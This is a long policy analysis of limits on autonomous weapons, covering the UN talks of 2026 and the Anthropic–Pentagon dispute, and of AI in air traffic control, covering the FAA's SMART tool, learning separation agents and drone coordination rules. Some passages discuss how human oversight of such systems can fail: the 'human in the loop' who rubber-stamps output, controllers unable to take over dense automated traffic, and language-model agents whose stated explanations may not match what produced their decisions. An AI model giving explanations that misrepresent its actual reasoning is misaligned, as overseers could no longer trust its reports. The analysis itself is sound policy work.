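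Ukraine perhaps has the best reason to make this objection, yet it was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Armies also have reason to avoid weapons whose effects they cannot predict, since such weapons may kill their own side, as Patriot did in 2003. The objection is stronger against the ban on autonomous weapons that target people. If such weapons were reliable and effective, a country that renounced them could be at a real disadvantage against one that had not.

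Wood points out that missile defences often cannot wait for human approval. This is a decisive objection to any rule that requires approval for every attack, but not to the ICRC's proposal, because missiles are military by nature and a ship's defences work in a small area for a short time. The hard case is a drone swarm near a town. Defences must also act quickly there, but civilian drones or aircraft may be among the targets.

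Finally, machines might fight more humanely than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could wait to be sure of a target, and would not kill out of fear or revenge. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages for reducing harm. The ICRC replies that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better results for civilians.

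The devastation cited in that reply also reflects which targets commanders chose and how much civilian harm they accepted, so it doesn't show what the weapons would do under stricter orders. But Arkin's argument also needs evidence that the weapons cause a lower rate of wrongful deaths than human crews do in the same conditions, including when an enemy tries to deceive the machine. No public test has established this. Such a result would weaken the case for banning weapons that target people and would be a reason to require their use in some situations.

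### National policy and the dispute with Anthropic

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a human in the loop. Senior officials had to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempted some systems from this review, including those that defended bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that an operator supervised them and they didn't select people as targets. A weapon had to be tested again if machine learning changed how it operated.

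As written, this retesting rule handles emergent strategies better than the international text does. But the directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress, and the deputy secretary could waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but did not rule them out for the future. The department held that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. When the talks failed, it declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went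 to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day.

Each side was partly right about who should decide. A developer knows more than its customer about how a model fails, so the customer has reason to listen to the developer's warnings about reliability. But elected governments, unlike companies, answer to the public for how they fight. A contractual limit is also a weak safeguard, because the customer can escape it by finding a supplier that doesn't ask for it.

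### The conference of November 2026

In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric called on governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). That autumn, 164 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution requesting a report on these weapons (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). In December 2024, 166 states in the full Assembly voted for a resolution that set up informal talks. Human Rights Watch reported that this resolution did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them.

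In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The number had hardly changed in three years, but the states were now asking for more. An "instrument" need not be a binding treaty, and fewer states support a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of one in August, and more than 95 that spoke in support of one in November.

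The decision lay with the members of the weapons convention, who met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they start negotiating binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Russian objections over procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

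After overnight talks, the members reached a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and will then recommend what legal form it should take. The members did not commit to binding rules. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

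Supporters of a treaty have a way around the veto. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 of the convention allows a state to propose a new protocol in writing, and a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of the members, at least 65, agree. The General Assembly is another possible forum. Either route could produce a treaty sooner, but probably without the states that build the most advanced weapons. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving the talks outside the convention. A treaty without the major powers could still make such weapons less acceptable and harder to sell, but it would do little about a flash war between two countries that had refused to sign.

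### Decision-support systems

All these proposals concern autonomous weapons, so they don't cover a decision-support system if a person formally approves each attack. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) gives two examples from the war in Gaza, Lavender and The Gospel, which according to journalists' investigations helped the Israeli army produce lists of people and targets. It cautions against confusing such systems with autonomous weapons. The legal distinction is clear, but an officer who approves a long list of names with little time for each may have no more real control than one who switches on an autonomous weapon.

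The expert group's chair explained in September that its definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not what its designers meant it for. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as tanks, falls under the definition. A weapon sent to attack a particular formation that people have picked out apparently does not. Software that recommends the formation is outside the text, although it may have made the most important decision. For example, the December draft asked states to reduce automation bias only among people who use autonomous weapons.

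Much of the evidence about emergent strategies in defence therefore concerns systems that the Geneva talks do not cover. Simpson's commander receives advice from a program and gives the order herself. The language models in Payne's games would most plausibly also be used as advisers in a real crisis.

Separate UN resolutions address military AI more widely. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records two votes from December 2025. The Assembly voted 167 to 5 to arrange informal exchanges on military AI. It also voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that people keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The states that voted against the second resolution included France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

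## Arguments for and against urgent limits in airspace management

The most disputed software in air traffic management only gives advice. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI tool called SMART to recommend routes and schedules, and members of Congress asked the agency to stop until it had shown that the tool was safe. Programs that would keep aircraft apart on their own are mostly still in simulators. The argument for limiting them now is based on what they might do in traffic much heavier than today's.

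### Who keeps aircraft apart today

Traffic managers work hours ahead, delaying or rerouting flights so that no part of the airspace gets more traffic than its controllers can handle. Controllers work minutes ahead, in teams that each look after one block of airspace, called a *sector*, and tell pilots by radio to turn, climb or change speed. Between airports, US controllers using radar must usually keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If both layers fail, airliners still have TCAS, their onboard collision-avoidance system.

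Small drones mostly stay outside this arrangement. They usually fly below 400 feet, and under the traditional rules someone on the ground has to keep each drone in sight. Delivery companies want to fly large numbers of drones out of sight, and other companies want to run electric air taxis over cities.

Controllers could not manage such traffic by radio, because the number of conflicts grows faster than the number of aircraft. Fifteen aircraft form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, and 150 form 11,175. Most pairs never come near each other, but if aircraft cross the same airspace on random courses, conflicts still increase roughly with the square of the traffic. Suppose 15 aircraft produce two conflicts an hour. Then 150 aircraft would produce about 200, and a controller who needed 20 seconds for each would have 67 minutes of work every hour. Fixed routes reduce the number of conflicts, and smaller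 sectors divide the work, but controllers then spend more time handing aircraft over to one another.

| Task | In use | Proposed or on trial |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing traffic flows | Traffic managers, with advice from SMART since September 2026 | Wider use of automated planning |
| Keeping airliners apart | Controllers | Learning agents, in simulators and shadow trials |
| Keeping delivery drones apart | Shared flight plans in some places | The same at much greater scale, or learned avoidance between fleets |
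| Preventing an imminent collision | TCAS on airliners | Learned controllers behind a runtime monitor |

### SMART and the objections to it

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest ways round it. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, already sold similar software to airlines. The $875 million often quoted as SMART's price is the value of a 12-year contract that also covers a new data system for the FAA's national command centre, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

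AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes how people handle the software's recommendations at several stages. FAA specialists in Washington look at the output and forward suggestions to the command centre in Virginia, which sends them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them, and airlines can then accept or decline a new route. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated throughout.

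The FAA began using the tool on 21 September 2026, starting with the three main airports around Washington. The same day, Don Beyer, the Democrat whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called on the agency to suspend it. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that he had learned the FAA had not consulted controllers on the design or trained them to use the tool. He wanted their feedback and independently verified stress tests before it went into use. The region was still recovering from the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Reagan National, which killed 67 people.

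Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, called the objection "complete stupidity," saying that the software only predicts conditions and people make the decisions. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, likewise said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the tool is for traffic managers and does not automate air traffic control.

This is a good answer to the fear that SMART will steer two aircraft into each other, but a less complete answer about safety in general, because traffic managers decide how much work controllers get. In a hypothetical example, a storm closes a route and SMART recommends sending 12 flights through a neighbouring sector that can safely hold 18 aircraft. The software predicts that five others will be there, for a total of 17. If nine are there instead, the controller still makes every decision about separation, but the wrong forecast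 has left her with 21 aircraft, three more than the sector can safely hold.

A conversation with Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, eased some of Beyer's worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. A week later Beyer nevertheless co-led a letter from more than two dozen House Democrats, which the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published. It asked the FAA to pause SMART and answer questions about it. Several concern evidence that an agency should have before launch:

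- Did the FAA complete and sign its own safety risk assessment?
- Which AI models does SMART use, and how do they perform in severe weather or with degraded data?
- Can staff override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and does anyone record this?
- What result would count as success in the planned 90-day evaluation?

The lawmakers also pointed out in their letter that federal policy classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", which requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and training for operators. They asked whether the FAA had applied this classification to SMART. Part of their complaint was that the FAA might not have followed existing limits.

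### Results since the launch

The FAA continued its rollout of SMART, extending it to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and to all 22 of its en-route control centres on 10 November, 50 days into the 90-day evaluation. The FAA reported that by then the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

That makes 3.6 flights a day, in a country where controllers handle more than 40,000. The savings total 30 hours of flying, which is real but small, and the average covers only rerouted flights. If some of these took up space on a route that other flights needed, the other flights may have lost time. A fair measurement would compare all traffic on similar days with and without the tool.

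Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Atlanta-area facilities had accepted 50 of SMART's 58 recommendations, or 86% (*Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). Controllers in Westin's experiment accepted 57% of their colleagues' solutions, though the task was different. High acceptance could mean that SMART's advice was good or that managers did not examine it closely. If the FAA published the reasons for the eight refusals and what happened to those flights, it would be easier to tell which.

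Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told the newspaper that the older system would often have ruled out flights that SMART's better weather information shows are possible. Advice to allow these flights may be the most valuable that the tool gives, but it also most needs checking, because a mistake could send aircraft towards a storm that the older system would have kept them away from.

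At a House hearing on 1 December, Bedford said that controllers' systems were separate from SMART and that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he named no benchmarks when asked which ones had justified the expansion. He said that airlines and others had wanted to try the tool on more routes. Such demand is a reason to expand a trial, but it doesn't show that the first stage had succeeded.

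Two dozen House Democrats wrote again in November, calling SMART a "largely untested system" and citing reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment. If the reports are true, the evaluation could miss problems that staff are best placed to notice.

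### Learning agents that keep aircraft apart

It is unclear whether SMART devises strategies in any interesting sense, because the FAA has not said publicly how SMART's models work. Researchers have built other programs that clearly do devise strategies. Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, trained agents to separate airliners on crossing and merging routes in a simulator. Each aircraft was an agent, and all used the same neural network. An agent could see its own position and speed and those of nearby aircraft, and it could slow down, speed up or keep its speed. Agents received a large penalty for breaking the separation minimum and a small one for coming close to breaking it.

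Nobody told the agents which aircraft should go first at a crossing, so they had to settle on a convention among themselves. In very dense simulated traffic, they resolved 99.97% of conflicts at intersections and all of them at merging points.

Whether 99.97% is good depends on how often conflicts arise. At the 200 conflicts an hour in the earlier example, three failures in 10,000 would mean one loss of separation about every 17 hours. Most of these would not end in a collision, since the aircraft could miss each other and TCAS would still be working. Even so, no air traffic service would accept that rate in one sector.

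The traffic was also cooperative, since every aircraft ran the same network. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) later added protections against uncertainty in aircraft positions and in the network itself. These significantly improved safety in unfamiliar conditions, which means the unprotected agents had been making avoidable mistakes there. A harder test would mix agents that different companies had trained separately, like the two delivery fleets that learned to pass on opposite sides.

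Language models can resolve conflicts between aircraft on a small scale. In *Automatic Control with Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024) gave language-model agents control of a simulator and tested them on 120 imminent conflicts involving up to four aircraft. The best version solved all but one, though with only 120 conflicts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4.6%. The agents also explained their decisions in plain language. This would be an advantage over an unexplained number if the explanations matched what had produced the decisions, but the experiment did not establish that they did.

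Project Bluebird, in Britain, aims to get closer to real operations. NATS, the country's main air traffic service, is working with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on AI agents that could control a section of airspace in *shadow trials*. In these trials, the agents receive live traffic data and decide what they would tell each pilot, but nobody sends the instructions.

A shadow trial can reveal an agent's bad decisions without endangering anyone, but it tests single decisions better than long sequences of them. If the agent would have turned a flight left and the real controller turns it right, the traffic a minute later differs from what the agent would have created. From then on, only a simulation can show whether the agent's plan would have worked. This makes shadow trials less useful for testing surprising strategies, which are likely to consist of long sequences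 of decisions.

### Drone traffic with a published convention

Operators of delivery drones have a simpler way to coordinate. Under a technical standard published by ASTM International in 2021, their computers exchange flight plans before take-off:

1. An operator's service describes the blocks of airspace that its drone will occupy, and when.
2. It asks a shared directory which other services have plans nearby, and gets the details from them.
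3. If its plan overlaps with an equally important one that is already in place, it normally has to change its own.
4. The directory registers the plan only if the service proves that it has seen the latest version of every plan nearby.

Suppose a drone has reserved a block above a street from 10:00 to 10:05, and a second operator wants to cross it at 10:03. The second operator can wait two minutes or choose another street. No network has to predict what the other drone will do, and an investigator can check the two plans against the rule to see who broke it. In 2024 the FAA allowed Wing and Zipline to share airspace near Dallas using this kind of coordination.

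People designed the convention that whoever files first has priority, but its effects can still surprise them. It gives operators a reason to reserve more space than they need, or to file early and cancel later. If enough operators did this, plans could fill the airspace while few drones were flying. Because the rule is written down, regulators can remedy this by charging for unused reservations or limiting the size of reservations.

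Shared plans also don't help with a drone that is blown off course or a helicopter that never filed a plan. Drones still need a way to avoid each other in flight, and a written convention for this can be very short. Pilots who meet head-on already have to turn right. Requiring the same of every drone would have prevented the hypothetical collision between Alder's drone and Birch's.

### What European and American regulators have proposed

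The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. The levels below come from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities; the examples are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Software that compiles statistics on past delays |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or decide | A program that suggests a route to a traffic manager |
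| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A program that sends speed changes to aircraft while a controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A network that separates drones with nobody watching |

SMART, as the FAA describes it, would be at Level 1. EASA says such a tool may need no special approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA says the tool should have to qualify to a standard that matches the risk. A traffic manager can check SMART's forecast by comparing it with a separate one, but a manager who only sees that the route looks reasonable is mostly relying on the tool. EASA also states that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

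EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for Levels 1 and 2, covering ethics, the human role and the evidence that a system works. According to AVweb, comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation, so controllers and drone operators don't yet have detailed rules of their own.

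The agency's concept paper of June 2026 goes further. It covers reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced AlphaGo's strategies, and Level 3 operations, in which the responsible person is far away or "not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). The agency took comments until 12 August. The paper is guidance for future rules and does not authorise anyone to run such a system, but it gives developers an idea of the evidence they will need, which is easier to use at the start of a project than at the end.

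In August 2025, the US FAA proposed letting companies routinely fly drones beyond the operator's sight without individual exemptions. The proposal relied on the approach used near Dallas, in which approved services exchange flight plans and monitor whether drones keep to them. It would also replace the traditional pilot with a flight coordinator who supervises largely automatic flights. Private pilots objected that drones would sometimes have the right of way over aircraft that do not broadcast their position, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened that part for comment.

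### The case for limits now

Supporters of early limits can argue that nobody could audit a convention that emerged among several companies' learning systems. An inspector can check a drone against a known rule, such as when to turn right, but has no such standard for a pattern the fleets worked out among themselves. The naming-game experiments support this concern, because whole groups developed preferences that tests of single agents missed. But that evidence comes from letter games, and no known aviation accident has had this cause. The evidence is a stronger argument for testing mixed fleets before they share airspace than for keeping learned software out of aviation.

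A stronger argument concerns failures that affect many aircraft at once. Suppose 20 flights each have a 5% chance of following a plan based on a bad forecast. On average, one flight goes wrong in either of these cases:

| How the flights are planned | Chance that five or more go wrong together |
|---|---|
| Each from a separate, independent forecast | 0.3% |
| All from one shared forecast | 5% |

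Five flights in trouble at once are much harder for a controller to handle than five on different days. In practice, forecasts are never fully independent. Bedford told Congress about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's existing weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He gave it as an example of where SMART could have helped. It also shows that one wrong weather picture can affect many flights, whichever system produces it.

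Failures can spread without AI. On 13 November 2026, three days after SMART went nationwide, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported that old equipment caused it. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bedford later told Congress that a contractor had forced through the installation of a router on a faulty line, and the resulting flood of signals overwhelmed the network.

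The failure disrupted 17 of the 22 control centres while nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Some radios and radars kept working, and controllers and pilots brought the flights down safely. They could do so partly because controllers had already been separating those aircraft and the traffic was light enough for people to manage.

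Neither condition would hold if software routinely separated four times as many aircraft as a controller could. Suppose it is separating 60 aircraft in one sector when it fails. If the controller needs five seconds to find each aircraft and work out where it is going, she needs five minutes to get a full picture. In that time, an airliner at 450 knots flies 37.5 nautical miles, more than seven times the separation minimum. The extra capacity therefore makes it impossible for her to take over. A regulator could limit traffic to what the backup can handle, but would give up much of the system's benefit unless the backup is also automatic.

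Controllers could also lose the skill to take over. The closest good evidence comes from pilots. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand flying had mostly survived years of automation, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A controller's job consists almost entirely of mental skills like these, so controllers' skills might fade faster than pilots' hand flying, though the sample was small and the job was different.

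### The case against further limits

Human controllers are also an imperfect safeguard. The FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026, more than 1,500 below its target of 12,563, and many work compulsory overtime. Westin's experiment suggests that busy controllers also check advice less carefully. A tool that spreads traffic out before it reaches them could improve their decisions. Dave Riley, a former controller, said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that SMART would give controllers another tool, but he doubted that it would do much about the shortage. If an agency uses better software as a reason to hire fewer people, it could cancel the reduction in workload that justified the software.

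Delay can also kill people, though how many depends on what is delayed. In a Swedish study by Schierbeck and colleagues (2023), drones carried defibrillators to suspected cardiac arrests. In 37 of 55 deliveries, the drone arrived before the ambulance, by a median of more than three minutes. A rule that grounded such flights for years could therefore lead to deaths. But these drones did not depend on fleets that learn their own traffic rules, so a limit on that kind of learning would not have grounded them. By contrast, cutting ten minutes from a flight to Atlanta mainly saves money, fuel and passengers' time.

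The strongest objection to urgent limits is that aviation already keeps out systems that nobody can show to be safe. Developers must trace what conventional flight software does back to written requirements, which is very hard to do for a neural network. EASA has handled early AI projects through special conditions, negotiated case by case. A new ban would add little to the existing controls on software that steers an airliner or gives its pilots emergency instructions, and it could stop the research that regulators need to write good rules.

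Rules cover advisory software less well. SMART is not part of the systems that controllers use to separate aircraft, so the FAA could put it into service without publishing the kind of evidence required for a collision-avoidance system. The Geneva talks left a similar gap for military decision-support systems.

### What controllers, pilots and other professionals want

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the US controllers' union, said it could not judge how SMART would affect controllers because it had no part in the design, testing or introduction. It has not called SMART dangerous, but it wants new technology to complement controllers' judgement, not replace it. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, argued that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, the unions would be saying so too. That is a reasonable criticism of the consultation,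 although unions might also withhold that assurance to protect jobs.

Flight dispatchers, who plan routes for airlines, may be more directly affected, because they receive SMART's suggestions. Jim Starnes of their professional association told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the impact "remains to be seen". The airlines' trade group called the tool one of the FAA's boldest initiatives in decades. Airlines gain most from shorter delays, so their support is better evidence that they want the tool than that it is safe.

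Pilots' associations have taken a firmer line on automation in the cockpit. The main American, European and international groups campaign together against flying airliners with one pilot. An EASA study in 2025 also found that nobody could yet show such flights to be as safe as those with two. The same standard would suit air traffic management, where whoever removes a person should have to show that safety does not fall.

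EASA has also surveyed a little over 200 aviation professionals about the ethics of AI. They were mildly favourable on average, at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, but about two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses described to them. Their worries included unclear accountability and the loss of skills. The survey is too small to represent the whole industry, but it suggests that professionals judge each use of AI separately, and that a single yes or no to "AI in aviation" would misrepresent what most of them think.

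### Four ways to set limits

| Option | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on learning in service | A system that changes after its tests | Faults and conventions learned in training |
| Frozen, certified versions | Untested updates | New combinations of versions |
| Reserved airspace | Harm to airliners and other outside traffic | Collisions inside the area, and aircraft that stray |
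| Staged authority | A sudden jump from laboratory to full control | Pressure to skip a stage |

A ban on learning in service would put little burden on developers at present, because they can train a network first and keep its weights fixed in flight. But drones with fixed weights could still change their behavior between flights if they keep a memory of earlier ones. The language models in the naming game had fixed weights, and they formed conventions from what they remembered of recent encounters. A ban would therefore have to cover any memory that lets one flight change how a drone behaves on the next.

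Certifying frozen versions makes each system easier to test and an accident easier to reconstruct, but the mix of versions in the air keeps changing. If five companies each have two versions in service, there are 55 pairings to check, counting each version with itself, and some problems appear only with three or more aircraft. Regulators could reduce the work by certifying each version against a published rule, such as turning right to avoid a collision, instead of against every other version.

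Reserved airspace suits drones, which can often land quickly if something goes wrong. It lets companies gather evidence about dense traffic without endangering airliners. People on the ground still bear some risk. Rescue helicopters must also be able to enter at short notice, so there needs to be a way to clear drones from the area that does not depend on the system under test.

Under staged authority, a program would move from shadow trials to giving advice, then to acting under supervision, and only then to acting alone. This is the only one of the four options in which each step produces evidence for the next, and it can include the other three. Each stage needs a pass mark that the people running the trial set in advance and cannot quietly drop. SMART had planned stages, but the FAA expanded it nationwide with 40 days of the evaluation left and no published pass mark.

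The number of trials also has to be large enough. If a system has had no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Even if none of SMART's first 180 reroutes had caused a problem, the rate could have been as high as 1.7%. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trouble-free reroutes, or 23 years at the pace of the first 50 days. Nationwide use would shorten that time, as would replaying recorded traffic in a simulator, which the FAA could do without putting passengers at risk.
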